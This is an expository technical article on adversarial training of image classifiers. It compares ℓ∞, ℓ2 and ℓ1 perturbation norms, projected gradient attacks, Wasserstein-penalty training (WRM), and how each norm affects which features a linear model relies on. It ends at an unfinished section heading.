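# The choice of perturbation norm in adversarial training, and what it does to robustness against different attacks

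## Background: adversarial training and ways to measure a perturbation

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. During training, an algorithm plays the attacker by altering each input, within some limit, to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered input. The designer has to choose how to measure that limit. For images, a cap on the largest change to any one pixel lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly, while a cap on the sum of all the changes lets the attacker concentrate larger changes on the few pixels that matter most. A model trained against one of these attacks may later face the other, so its robustness to each has to be assessed separately.

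*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) drew attention to the problem that adversarial training addresses. It describes photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, classified correctly until barely visible changes to their pixel values made it label them as ostriches. The paper called such altered inputs adversarial examples. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely legible, yet about half were still classified correctly, while deliberately chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not limited to one badly trained model.

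### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's prediction for an input x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an attacker inside this problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

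Here E is the average over pairs of inputs and labels, δ is the perturbation that the attacker adds to x, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. The choice of S defines the threat model. The inner maximization is the problem of attacking a given model, and the outer minimization is the problem of training a model that is robust to the attack. If the inner maximum is small for some input, no perturbation in S can cause a large loss on that input, but a perturbation outside S might.

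In practice, each training step uses an attack algorithm to search for a damaging δ for every input in the batch, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, but they observed that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

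### Norms, norm balls and dual norms

Suppose an input has d features, so that δ is a list of d numbers δ₁, …, δ_d. Four measures of its size recur in the literature:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.
- ℓ0 is the number of features that change at all. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its ℓ0 size as it was.

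The usual choice for S is a norm ball, the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most a radius ε. In three dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, the ℓ2 ball is an ordinary ball and the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron. At a corner of the cube, every feature has changed by ε, while at a corner of the octahedron only one has.

The dual norm gives the most that a perturbation of size 1 can add to a linear function. For a list of weights w,

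‖w‖* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1,

where w·δ is the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In general ℓp and ℓq are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a linear classifier this settles the inner maximum completely: an attacker with radius ε can lower the classifier's score for the correct class, relative to its decision threshold, by exactly ε‖w‖*. An ℓ∞ attacker therefore profits from the sum of all the weights, and an ℓ1 attacker only from the largest one.

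### The projected gradient attack

A neural network is not linear, and its inner maximum is much harder to find. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that the exact search is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit whose response has a kink at zero. (Their own method replaces the hard limit on δ with a price, usually the squared Euclidean distance.) Most adversarial training therefore settles for an approximate search, the projected gradient attack or PGD:

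1. Start from the input, or from a random point in the norm ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. Its entry gᵢ tells how fast the loss rises as feature i increases.
3. Move a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the result lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

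Steps 3 and 4 both depend on the norm. A short step δ raises the loss by about g·δ, so the best step maximizes g·δ within a small ball of radius ε. This step is different for each norm.

Under ℓ∞, each feature can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best step is δ = ε·sign(g), which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁.

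Under ℓ2, ε limits the combined size of the changes to all features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points the same way as g. The best step is therefore the normalised gradient scaled by ε, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which changes each feature in proportion to its influence and gives a rise of ε‖g‖₂.

Under ℓ1, the sizes of the changes to all features can sum to at most ε, and each unit of change to feature i raises the linearized loss by at most |gᵢ|. The best step therefore moves only the feature with the largest |gᵢ|, by ε, and the rise is ε‖g‖∞. In all three cases the rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

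The ℓ1 step makes a poor algorithm if followed literally. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that each round changes only one entry of the perturbation, so a few dozen rounds change very little of an image. They instead moved all the features whose gradients rank in a chosen top fraction. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, gave a better reason to change many features at once. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker who has pushed the most influential pixel to the end of its range must use the rest of the budget on the next one, and so on. With random pixel values and a radius of 12, the best step under this constraint changes more than 24 features on average. Croce and Hein also found that earlier ℓ1 attacks could not reach part of the permitted set because of how they handled the pixel range, which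 made published figures for ℓ1 robustness too high.

PGD searches only approximately for the most damaging perturbation. When Mądry and colleagues restarted ℓ∞ PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. At large radii, networks trained against a weaker, one-step attack learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to PGD. Any attack can find a damaging perturbation but cannot rule out a worse one, so robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The bound is loose under gradient masking, when the model's gradients fail to guide the attack to damaging perturbations that exist.

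### An example with four features

Suppose a model has four input features and a gradient g = (3, 1, 1, 1), so the first feature has three times the influence of each of the others. We give each attacker a radius at which its best perturbation has Euclidean length 1.

| Attacker | Radius | Best perturbation | Rise in loss | Share of the rise from feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 50% |
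| ℓ2 | 1 | (0.87, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29) | 3.46 | 75% |
| ℓ1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 100% |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers tie only because of the gradient values chosen here. With g = (5, 1, 1, 1), the ℓ∞ attacker would gain 4 and the ℓ1 attacker 5. With g = (1, 1, 1, 1), they would gain 2 and 1 respectively. The ℓ2 attacker's step is the same as the ℓ∞ step when all features matter equally, and it approaches the ℓ1 step as one feature comes to dominate.

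The ℓ2 attacker gains the most in the table because the comparison fixed Euclidean length, which is the limit its step is optimal for. This doesn't make it the most dangerous attacker under other limits. If no attacker may change any feature by more than 0.5, the ℓ∞ attacker still gains 3, while the ℓ2 step, scaled down to fit, gains 2 and the ℓ1 step gains 1.5. If the sizes of the changes must instead sum to 1, the order reverses, and the gains are 1.5 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 3 for ℓ1.

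### Why radii under different norms do not compare

The same difficulty is much larger for real images. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 features. On a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, the customary radii that Croce and Hein list are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. (One level of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, so the ℓ∞ attacker may shift each value by eight levels.)

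A corner of that ℓ∞ ball has ℓ2 length 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is roughly three and a half times the usual ℓ2 radius. Its ℓ1 length is 8/255 × 3,072, or about 96, roughly eight times the usual ℓ1 radius. The ℓ∞ ball still doesn't contain the other two, because they allow larger changes to a single value. The next table gives the largest change that each ball permits, in levels out of 255, when the attacker alters one value and when the attacker alters all 3,072 equally.

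| Norm and radius | One value alone | All values equally |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | about 127 | about 2.3 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 255 (the full range) | about 1 |

No ball in the table contains another. An ℓ2 ball with a radius of 1.74 would contain the ℓ∞ ball, but it would also let the attacker change any three values from their minimum to their maximum. So a model with 50% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and 60% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 is not "more robust to ℓ2" in any useful sense, since other radii would have produced other figures. Two models can be compared under the same attack with the same radius. Comparisons across papers need care because the radii vary. Tramèr and Boneh, for example, used 4/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and about 7.8 for ℓ1.

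### How each norm entered the field, and why ℓ∞ became the default

ℓ2 was the first of these measures used in work on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its range. They solved this approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. They also trained a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on data that included a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with conventional regularisation alone. But running a separate optimisation for every example was too slow for general use.

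A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued for ℓ∞ from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. This limit applies to each feature separately, which is what ℓ∞ measures. The paper also explained how such small changes could do harm. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, a perturbation of ε per feature can shift its output by εmn, which grows with the number of features even though the change to each feature stays the same size. The paper then introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each example requires only one gradient, so adversarial training became fast. On MNIST, with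 a radius of 0.25, adversarial training reduced the network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that tries to change as few input features as possible, a count measured by the ℓ0 norm. The attack computes how each feature affects each output of the network, then changes the features most useful for reaching a chosen wrong label. It succeeded for 97% of MNIST digits while changing 4.02% of the features on average, or about 32 of 784 pixels.

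By 2016 all three measures were in use, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) built a strong attack for each in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They attributed to Goodfellow and co-authors the view that ℓ∞ is the optimal choice, but did not endorse or reject it, saying that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

The field settled on ℓ∞ although no one had shown it was the right measure. Convenience probably mattered a good deal. Mądry and colleagues described the ℓ∞ ball as a "natural notion" that others had recently studied, and left better measures of perceptual similarity to future research. They took sign steps because these made the step size simpler to choose. Every feature moves by the same known amount in each round, and their CIFAR-10 recipe of seven steps of two levels covers most of the 16-level width of the ball. The recipe worked better than earlier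 methods, and the trained network kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack, with 87.3% on unaltered images. No comparable recipe existed for ℓ1. Croce and Hein noted that PGD for ℓ1 had no established form as late as 2021 and that other groups had reported trouble with training.

The precision argument does not justify the default radius, because it supports ignoring only changes of less than one level and the usual radius is eight levels. Goodfellow and colleagues had to justify their radius of 0.25 on MNIST differently. They argued that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits.

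Benchmarks then reinforced this habit. In December 2021, ℓ∞ with radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was the most commonly reported task of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). That paper argued that the setting was unrealistically strong because even simple detectors picked out nearly all the altered images, while other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect.

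## The case for an attacker who moves influential features

Sinha and colleagues trained their models against an ℓ2 attacker, although most work on adversarial training considered ℓ∞ attacks. They wrote that ℓ∞ attacks "allow imperceptible perturbations to all input features", but they thought it sensible in most scenarios to prepare for "weaker adversaries that instead perturb influential features more". Influential features are those where a small change has a large effect on the loss.

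The paper doesn't describe these scenarios or cite evidence about what attackers do. It covers another reason for the same choice much more fully: under some conditions, an algorithm can solve the attacker's problem when the attacker is penalized for squared Euclidean distance.

### A price instead of a limit

Instead of putting a hard limit on each perturbation, Sinha and colleagues charge the attacker a transport cost. Moving an input x with label y to x′ with label y′ costs

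c = ‖x − x′‖₂² if y′ = y, and c = ∞ if y′ ≠ y.

Because changing a label has infinite cost, the attacker can alter a picture of a cat but can't relabel it as a dog. The cost of altering the picture is based on squared distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the cost.

The same cost measures how far an attacker has shifted a whole distribution of data. Suppose the attacker turns the original distribution P₀ into another distribution P. Many plans could achieve this, each sending the points of P₀ to different points of P. The Wasserstein distance W(P, P₀) is the average cost of the cheapest plan. The attacker may choose any P within a Wasserstein ball, W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, so ρ is a budget for the average squared change. Training then looks for the θ that minimizes

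max of E_P[L(θ, x, y)] over all P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

A search over every possible distribution looks hopeless, but a duality result reduces it to a separate search for each input. For any budget ρ > 0, the maximum above equals

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(θ, x, y)] },

where φ_γ(θ, x, y) = max over x′ of { L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x − x′‖₂² }.

The number γ is a penalty per unit of squared distance that the attacker moves an input. Under this penalty, the attacker can choose the best move for each input separately, because that move depends only on γ and the loss around the input. The surrogate loss φ_γ is the loss after the best move minus γ times the squared distance moved. Adding γρ to the average surrogate loss gives an upper bound on the average loss that an attacker with budget ρ can cause. The lowest such bound over all values of γ equals the highest average loss this attacker can cause.

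Sinha and colleagues then gave up choosing ρ in advance. They fixed γ and minimized the average surrogate loss, so the attacker's budget became whatever it was worth spending at that price. A high γ means a weak attacker. Their training method, WRM, repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example (x, y).
2. Starting from x, use gradient ascent to find a point x̂ that approximately maximizes L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x − x′‖₂². In their experiments this took 15 steps.
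3. Change θ slightly in the direction that lowers L(θ, x̂, y).

WRM penalizes the distance between x′ and x, whereas PGD projects x′ back into a ball. At each ascent step, the gradient of the loss pushes x′ away from x and the penalty pulls it back, more strongly the farther it has gone. Training with WRM took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

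### How the attacker divides the budget

Close to x, the loss is roughly linear with gradient g, and a perturbation δ earns the attacker g·δ − γ‖δ‖₂². This is a sum of separate terms, gᵢδᵢ − γδᵢ², one for each feature. Each term peaks where its slope gᵢ − 2γδᵢ is zero, so the best perturbation is

δ = g/(2γ).

Each feature moves in proportion to its gradient. A feature with three times the influence of another moves three times as far and uses nine times as much of the squared budget. With the gradient (3, 1, 1, 1) from the four-feature example and γ = √3, the perturbation is (0.87, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29), the same as the ℓ2 attacker's step in that example.

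δ always points in the same direction as the hard-limit ℓ2 attacker's perturbation, but its length, ‖g‖₂/(2γ), varies from input to input. For example, if two inputs have gradients of lengths 3 and 1, they move by 3/(2γ) and 1/(2γ). If the average squared budget is 1, the squares of these moves must average 1, which gives γ ≈ 1.12. The first input therefore moves by 1.34 and the second by 0.45. The average loss rises by (3 × 1.34 + 1 × 0.45)/2, or about 2.24, compared with 2 under a hard limit of 1 on each input.

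WRM differs from standard ℓ∞ training in its norm, which concentrates the perturbation budget on influential features, and in its penalty on distance, which concentrates the budget on inputs where the loss is steep. A penalty on squared ℓ∞ distance would have only the second effect, as the optimal perturbations for a linear loss show.

| Attacker | Best perturbation | Division among features | Division among inputs |
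|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ℓ∞ limit | ε·sign(g) | Equal | Equal |
| Hard ℓ2 limit | εg/‖g‖₂ | Proportional to gradient | Equal |
| Price on squared ℓ∞ | (‖g‖₁/2γ)·sign(g) | Equal | More where ‖g‖₁ is large |
| Price on squared ℓ2 (WRM) | g/(2γ) | Proportional to gradient | More where ‖g‖₂ is large |

The division among inputs becomes extreme if the attacker cares only about the number of mistakes. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) showed that such an attacker should use the budget greedily, starting with the inputs that need the smallest change to be misclassified. Suppose a classifier is right on 100 equally likely inputs, and the most vulnerable one needs a change of 0.5 to be misclassified. If the average budget is 0.002, the paper's formula gives a worst-case error of 0.002/0.5, or 0.4%. The attacker uses the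 whole budget on that one input, which is enough to move 40% of its probability. If each input instead had its own hard limit of 0.002, the attacker could not cause any mistakes.

This changes the training objective. With a hard limit of ε, the objective counts the inputs that an attacker can push into the wrong class with a perturbation of size at most ε, even if a much smaller one would be enough. Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved that with a small shared budget, the best classifier makes as few mistakes as possible on the original data and then maximizes the size of the smallest perturbation that would cause another. With a larger budget, it maximizes the average perturbation size needed to cause a mistake over a certain fraction of the most vulnerable inputs.

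Ordinary attacks do not use all this freedom. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that existing protocols send all of each input's probability to a single altered version. Its own attack collects several candidates for each input and optimizes how much probability to send to each within the shared budget. A test with ordinary PGD can therefore understate what the attacker in WRM's threat model could do.

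### Why squared Euclidean distance makes the search easier

Suppose moving a single feature by δ changes the loss by 3δ + 2δ², so each further unit of movement raises the loss more than the last. Subtracting a penalty of γδ² leaves the attacker with 3δ + (2 − γ)δ². If γ = 3, this peaks at δ = 1.5. If γ = 2.5, it peaks at δ = 3. If γ = 2, there is no peak, and the attacker gains by moving ever farther.

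The same calculation works for many features. Suppose that the gradient of the loss changes by at most K (written L in the papers) per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most K in any direction, while the penalty −γ‖x − x′‖₂² curves downwards by 2γ in every direction. If γ > K/2, their sum curves downwards everywhere, so the attacker's problem is concave and has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck.

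Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ K, with strong concavity when γ > K, because their theorem covers any cost whose curvature is at least 1. Plain squared distance has curvature 2, so γ ≥ K/2 is enough. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition in this form.

Once the problem is concave, gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation quickly, since each step reduces the remaining error by a constant factor. The worst perturbation also changes smoothly with θ, so Danskin's theorem applies exactly, which it does not for the networks of Mądry and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues used this to prove that WRM approaches a stationary point of its training objective, where the gradient with respect to θ is zero. After T updates, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√T, plus an error that depends on how precisely each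 attack was solved. Ordinary neural network training has the same rate.

The proof needs a finite K. A ReLU network doesn't have one because its gradient jumps at each kink, so Sinha and colleagues recommended smooth units such as the ELU instead.

#### The squared ℓ∞ and ℓ1 costs

The argument fails when ℓ∞ replaces the Euclidean norm. Suppose an attacker changes one feature by 1 and another by 0.2. The squared ℓ∞ distance is 1. Raising the second change to 0.9 leaves the distance at 1, so the penalty adds no downward curvature in that direction, however large γ is. If the loss curves upwards there, so does the attacker's net gain. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that their computational guarantee does not hold for this penalty. Plain gradient ascent may also be slow, because the penalty acts only on the features that have changed most.

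They proposed a proximal algorithm, which handles the loss and the price in alternate steps:

1. Move along the gradient of the loss, ignoring the price.
2. Cap the size of every feature's change at a common value, which depends on the price and on the changes themselves.

The cap is the value at which the total amount trimmed equals the cap times a penalty weight. If the changes are 1, 0.6 and 0.1 and the weight is 1, the cap is 0.53, because trimming the first two to that level removes 0.47 and 0.07. The result resembles a step of ℓ∞ PGD with an adaptive radius. The capping step is exact, but the overall method is a heuristic because the loss may not be concave.

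The squared ℓ1 cost has a similar defect. If an attacker shifts change from one feature to another, going from (1, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), the sum of the changes stays at 1, so the cost does not change. The guarantee therefore does not cover the attacker who concentrates most on influential features, even though those features were the stated reason for moving away from ℓ∞.

#### How strong an attacker the guarantee allows

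A large penalty γ on moving the data makes the attacker's problem easy to solve but also keeps the attacker close to the original data. Sinha and colleagues therefore claimed a guarantee only for small to moderate robustness. In their main experiment on MNIST digits, the attacker's problem was concave for 98% of the training inputs. When they halved γ, it was non-concave for more than 10% of them. They wrote that WRM becomes a heuristic like the other methods when γ is this small.

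Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues consider the restriction much more damaging for large networks. K is hard to bound. Even the simpler task of finding the exact limit on how fast a network's output can change is NP-hard, and loose bounds for AlexNet are on the order of a million. If the designer sets γ high enough to be safe, perturbations shrink towards zero and adversarial training becomes ordinary training. They argue that useful values of γ lie well below the threshold.

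They kept the squared Euclidean penalty and looked for a better attack at those lower penalty weights. They started from the fact that, in an optimal attack, no exchange of destinations among the inputs can reduce the total squared distance. Gradient ascent run separately on each input can violate this condition. In their two-dimensional example, a point at (−1, 1) climbs to (2.17, 1.98), while a point at (1, −1) climbs to (−3.96, −2.00). The two squared distances add up to about 36.6. Exchanging the destinations would reduce that total by almost a quarter, to about 28.0, and leave the total loss unchanged because the same two destinations are in use.

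One remedy is to pool the destinations found for a batch of inputs and restart each input from the best one for it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that, for any γ above zero, this attack approaches the true maximum as the batch grows. Another is to train a network to produce the altered inputs, with an architecture that rules out wasteful exchanges. They compared both remedies with simpler training on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at ℓ2 radius 0.5.

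| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ℓ2 limit | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Price, separate gradient ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Price, pooled destinations | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
| Price, trained attack network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

With separate gradient ascent, the method closest to WRM, penalizing perturbation size did no better than setting a hard limit in the same norm. The penalty helped only when the attacker used a better search, which took five to six times the running time of the hard-limit method. The comparison tested robustness to ℓ2 attacks, so it cannot show whether ℓ2 was the right norm to train on.

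### Is this attacker weaker, and does it concentrate?

Whether the Euclidean attacker is "weaker" depends on the radius. At the same numerical radius it is weaker, because the ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. It is also weaker under the rule Sinha and colleagues used to compare WRM with ℓ∞ training. They set the ℓ∞ radius to the average size of the largest single change made by WRM's attacker. In the four-feature example this radius is 0.87, and the ℓ∞ attacker can raise the loss by 5.2, compared with 3.46 for the Euclidean attacker.

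With a larger budget, the order reverses. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε has a squared length of at most dε², where d is the number of features, so a Wasserstein ball with ρ = dε² contains every ℓ∞ attack of that radius. An MNIST image has 784 features, so covering Goodfellow and colleagues' radius of 0.25 requires a budget of 49, enough to move every image by a Euclidean distance of 7. The average MNIST image has a length of 9.2, so an attacker with this budget could nearly erase many of the digits.

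Against a hard ℓ2 limit with the same squared budget, WRM's attacker is never weaker. Sinha and colleagues wrote this as a chain of inequalities. For a set of n test inputs,

(1/n) Σᵢ max{ L(θ, x′, yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖₂² ≤ ρ } ≤ max{ E_P[L] : W(P, P_test) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ),

where P_test is the distribution of the test inputs. The left-hand side is the average damage by an attacker who may spend at most ρ on each input. That attacker's average spending is also at most ρ, so the Wasserstein ball already includes the attack. The ball also includes attacks that spend more on some inputs and less on others, such as the pair of moves of lengths 1.34 and 0.45. The expression on the right is the basis of WRM's certificate, a proven bound on the average loss.

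WRM's attacker concentrates only moderately on influential features. If one of 784 features has a gradient of 10 and the rest have a gradient of 1, the influential feature accounts for 1.3% of the rise in loss under an ℓ∞ attack, 11% under WRM's attack and 100% under an ℓ1 attack, ignoring the limits on pixel values. WRM's attacker still changes all 784 features, and the many weak ones together cause most of the rise in loss. The phrase "influential features more" is therefore accurate as a comparison with ℓ∞, but ℓ1 or ℓ0 is a much better match for an attacker who alters a few decisive features and leaves the rest alone.

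### Threat or convenience

Sinha and colleagues probably chose squared Euclidean distance more for its mathematical properties than for the attacker it models. If they had only wanted to model an attacker who prefers influential features, ℓ1 would have been a better choice, and the duality result allows it, along with a wide range of other costs. They note that an infinite cost outside a small region of an image would confine the attacker to that region. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses specially designed costs, none of which is a metric. Squared Euclidean distance differs from the other two norms in its curvature, and Sinha and colleagues list the "limited class of Wasserstein costs" among the weaknesses of their convergence theorem.

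The hard limit of Mądry and colleagues belongs to the same family, with a cost of zero for any move within ε and an infinite cost beyond it. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) calls this the most popular cost but "too singular" for the statistical properties it sets out to prove, partly because the resulting adversarial risk is not always continuous. This objection is also about what can be proved rather than what attackers do.

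A hard limit has the advantage that its inner maximum bounds the loss on each input separately. WRM bounds only the average loss, so the loss on one input can be high if it is lower on others. How much this matters depends on the attacker. A spammer who pays to alter thousands of messages might well pool a budget across them. A limit on each input is the more natural model for someone altering one road sign, who gains nothing from leaving other signs untouched.

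The guarantee no longer holds once perturbations are large, so curvature can't help in choosing between attackers. At the end of their paper, Sinha and colleagues doubted that the usual ℓ∞ defences offer much reassurance against large perturbations, since an ℓ∞ attack with a large budget can make an image unrecognisable to people. An ℓ1 attack, by contrast, allows "a concerted perturbation to critical regions of the image". They credited ℓ∞ models with building a foundation for security research in deep learning, but thought that progress against large perturbations might require moving beyond them.

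## Theory: how the norm decides which features a model can rely on

The attacker's norm determines how large a perturbation is needed to alter each feature, and adversarial training makes a model rely less on features that small perturbations can alter. For linear models, simple algebra gives the effect exactly. Several papers also construct artificial data on which making a model more robust to one kind of attack makes it less robust to another. It is harder to determine whether this trade-off is also unavoidable for photographs.

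### How an attack lowers the margin of a linear model

A linear classifier with weights w predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. Its margin on an input with label y is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. An attacker with ℓp radius ε can lower it by ε times the dual norm of the weights, so the worst margin is

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

If this number is positive, no attack in the ball can change the prediction. The ℓp distance from x to the decision boundary is therefore |w·x|/‖w‖q. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes this distance as a normalized margin.

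Adversarial training of a linear classifier is thus ordinary training with every margin reduced by ε‖w‖q. The model can compensate by fitting the data with larger margins or by making ‖w‖q smaller. This pressure towards small weights is a form of regularization, and the attacker's norm determines which measure of the weights it shrinks: the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attacker, their Euclidean length for ℓ2, and their largest absolute value for ℓ1.

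### An exact formula for regression

A linear regression model predicts a number, β·x, and the usual loss is the squared error. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, worked out how far an attacker with a shared budget can raise the average loss. Their threat model is the same as WRM's, with an average budget of ρ, except that the cost is squared ℓp distance instead of squared Euclidean distance. If MSE is the mean squared error on the original data, the highest mean squared error the attacker can cause is

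(√MSE + √ρ ‖β‖q)².

The proof uses the Wasserstein duality result from the previous section, which replaces the budget with a price γ:

1. Let r = y − β·x be the error on one input. By the definition of the dual norm, moving the input a distance t can increase |r| by at most t‖β‖q. The attacker's best net gain is therefore the maximum over t of (|r| + t‖β‖q)² − γt².
2. If γ is greater than ‖β‖q², the maximum is γr²/(γ − ‖β‖q²), at t = |r|‖β‖q/(γ − ‖β‖q²). At a lower price the gain has no limit.
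3. Averaging over the inputs and adding γρ gives γρ + γMSE/(γ − ‖β‖q²). The lowest value of this expression over γ is the formula above.

The published theorem covers every p above 1. The same steps also work for p = 1, with ‖β‖∞ as the penalty.

For an ℓ∞ attacker, minimizing the formula is equivalent to minimizing √MSE + √ρ‖β‖₁. This is the square-root lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. For an ℓ2 attacker, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of β, as in ridge regression, which shrinks weights but usually doesn't set any to zero. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) draws the same parallels for attackers with a hard limit on each input.

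A hard limit of ε changes the formula only slightly. The worst mean squared error is then the average of (|r| + ε‖β‖q)², which expands to

MSE + 2ε‖β‖q × (average of |r|) + ε²‖β‖q².

When ρ = ε², the formula for a shared budget has √MSE in place of the average of |r| but is otherwise the same, including the norm of the weights.

The dual norm also appears with other losses. Blanchet and co-authors showed that when perturbations are measured by distance instead of squared distance, the worst-case average loss of logistic regression is its ordinary average loss plus ρ‖β‖q. The same holds for the hinge loss of support vector machines. Ho-Nguyen and Wright considered an attacker who tries to cause as many misclassifications as possible. Training against that attacker means minimizing ρ‖w‖q plus an average ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises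 from 0 to 1.

### Same predictions, different weights

Suppose a regression model has four features, and in the training data the first is always three times as large as each of the others. A typical input is (3, 1, 1, 1). The weights (2, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) all give a prediction of 6 for this input, and they agree on every other training input. The training data alone give no reason to choose one set of weights over another.

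An attacker can break the fixed ratio between the features, so the three models differ in their robustness. The table gives the worst mean squared error under each attack norm when MSE = 1 and ρ = 0.25.

| Attacker's cost | Penalty | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ∞ | ‖β‖₁ | 4 | 6.25 | 9 |
| Squared ℓ2 | ‖β‖₂ | 4 | 3.48 | 4 |
| Squared ℓ1 | ‖β‖∞ | 4 | 3.06 | 2.25 |

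The weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have Euclidean length 2, so ℓ2 training favours neither. ℓ∞ training favours (2, 0, 0, 0), which is the most robust to the ℓ∞ attacker of all the weights that make these predictions. ℓ1 training favours (1, 1, 1, 1), which is the most robust of them to the ℓ1 attacker. The best choice against the ℓ2 attacker is the compromise in the middle column.

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift all four features by the same amount, although the first carries three times as much signal as any other. Relying on the three weaker features therefore adds more vulnerability than information. The ℓ1 attacker has to divide a fixed total perturbation among the features, so it does the least damage to a model that spreads its weight evenly.

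ℓ∞ training can therefore concentrate a model's reliance on a few features, which makes those features influential. If an ℓ1 attacker changes the first feature by 1, the prediction of the (2, 0, 0, 0) model changes by 2. No ℓ1 perturbation of size 1 can change the prediction of the (1, 1, 1, 1) model by more than 1. This supports Sinha and colleagues' concern about attackers who concentrate on influential features, since training against an ℓ∞ attacker can increase exposure to exactly that kind of attack.

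### How strongly ℓ∞ training concentrates

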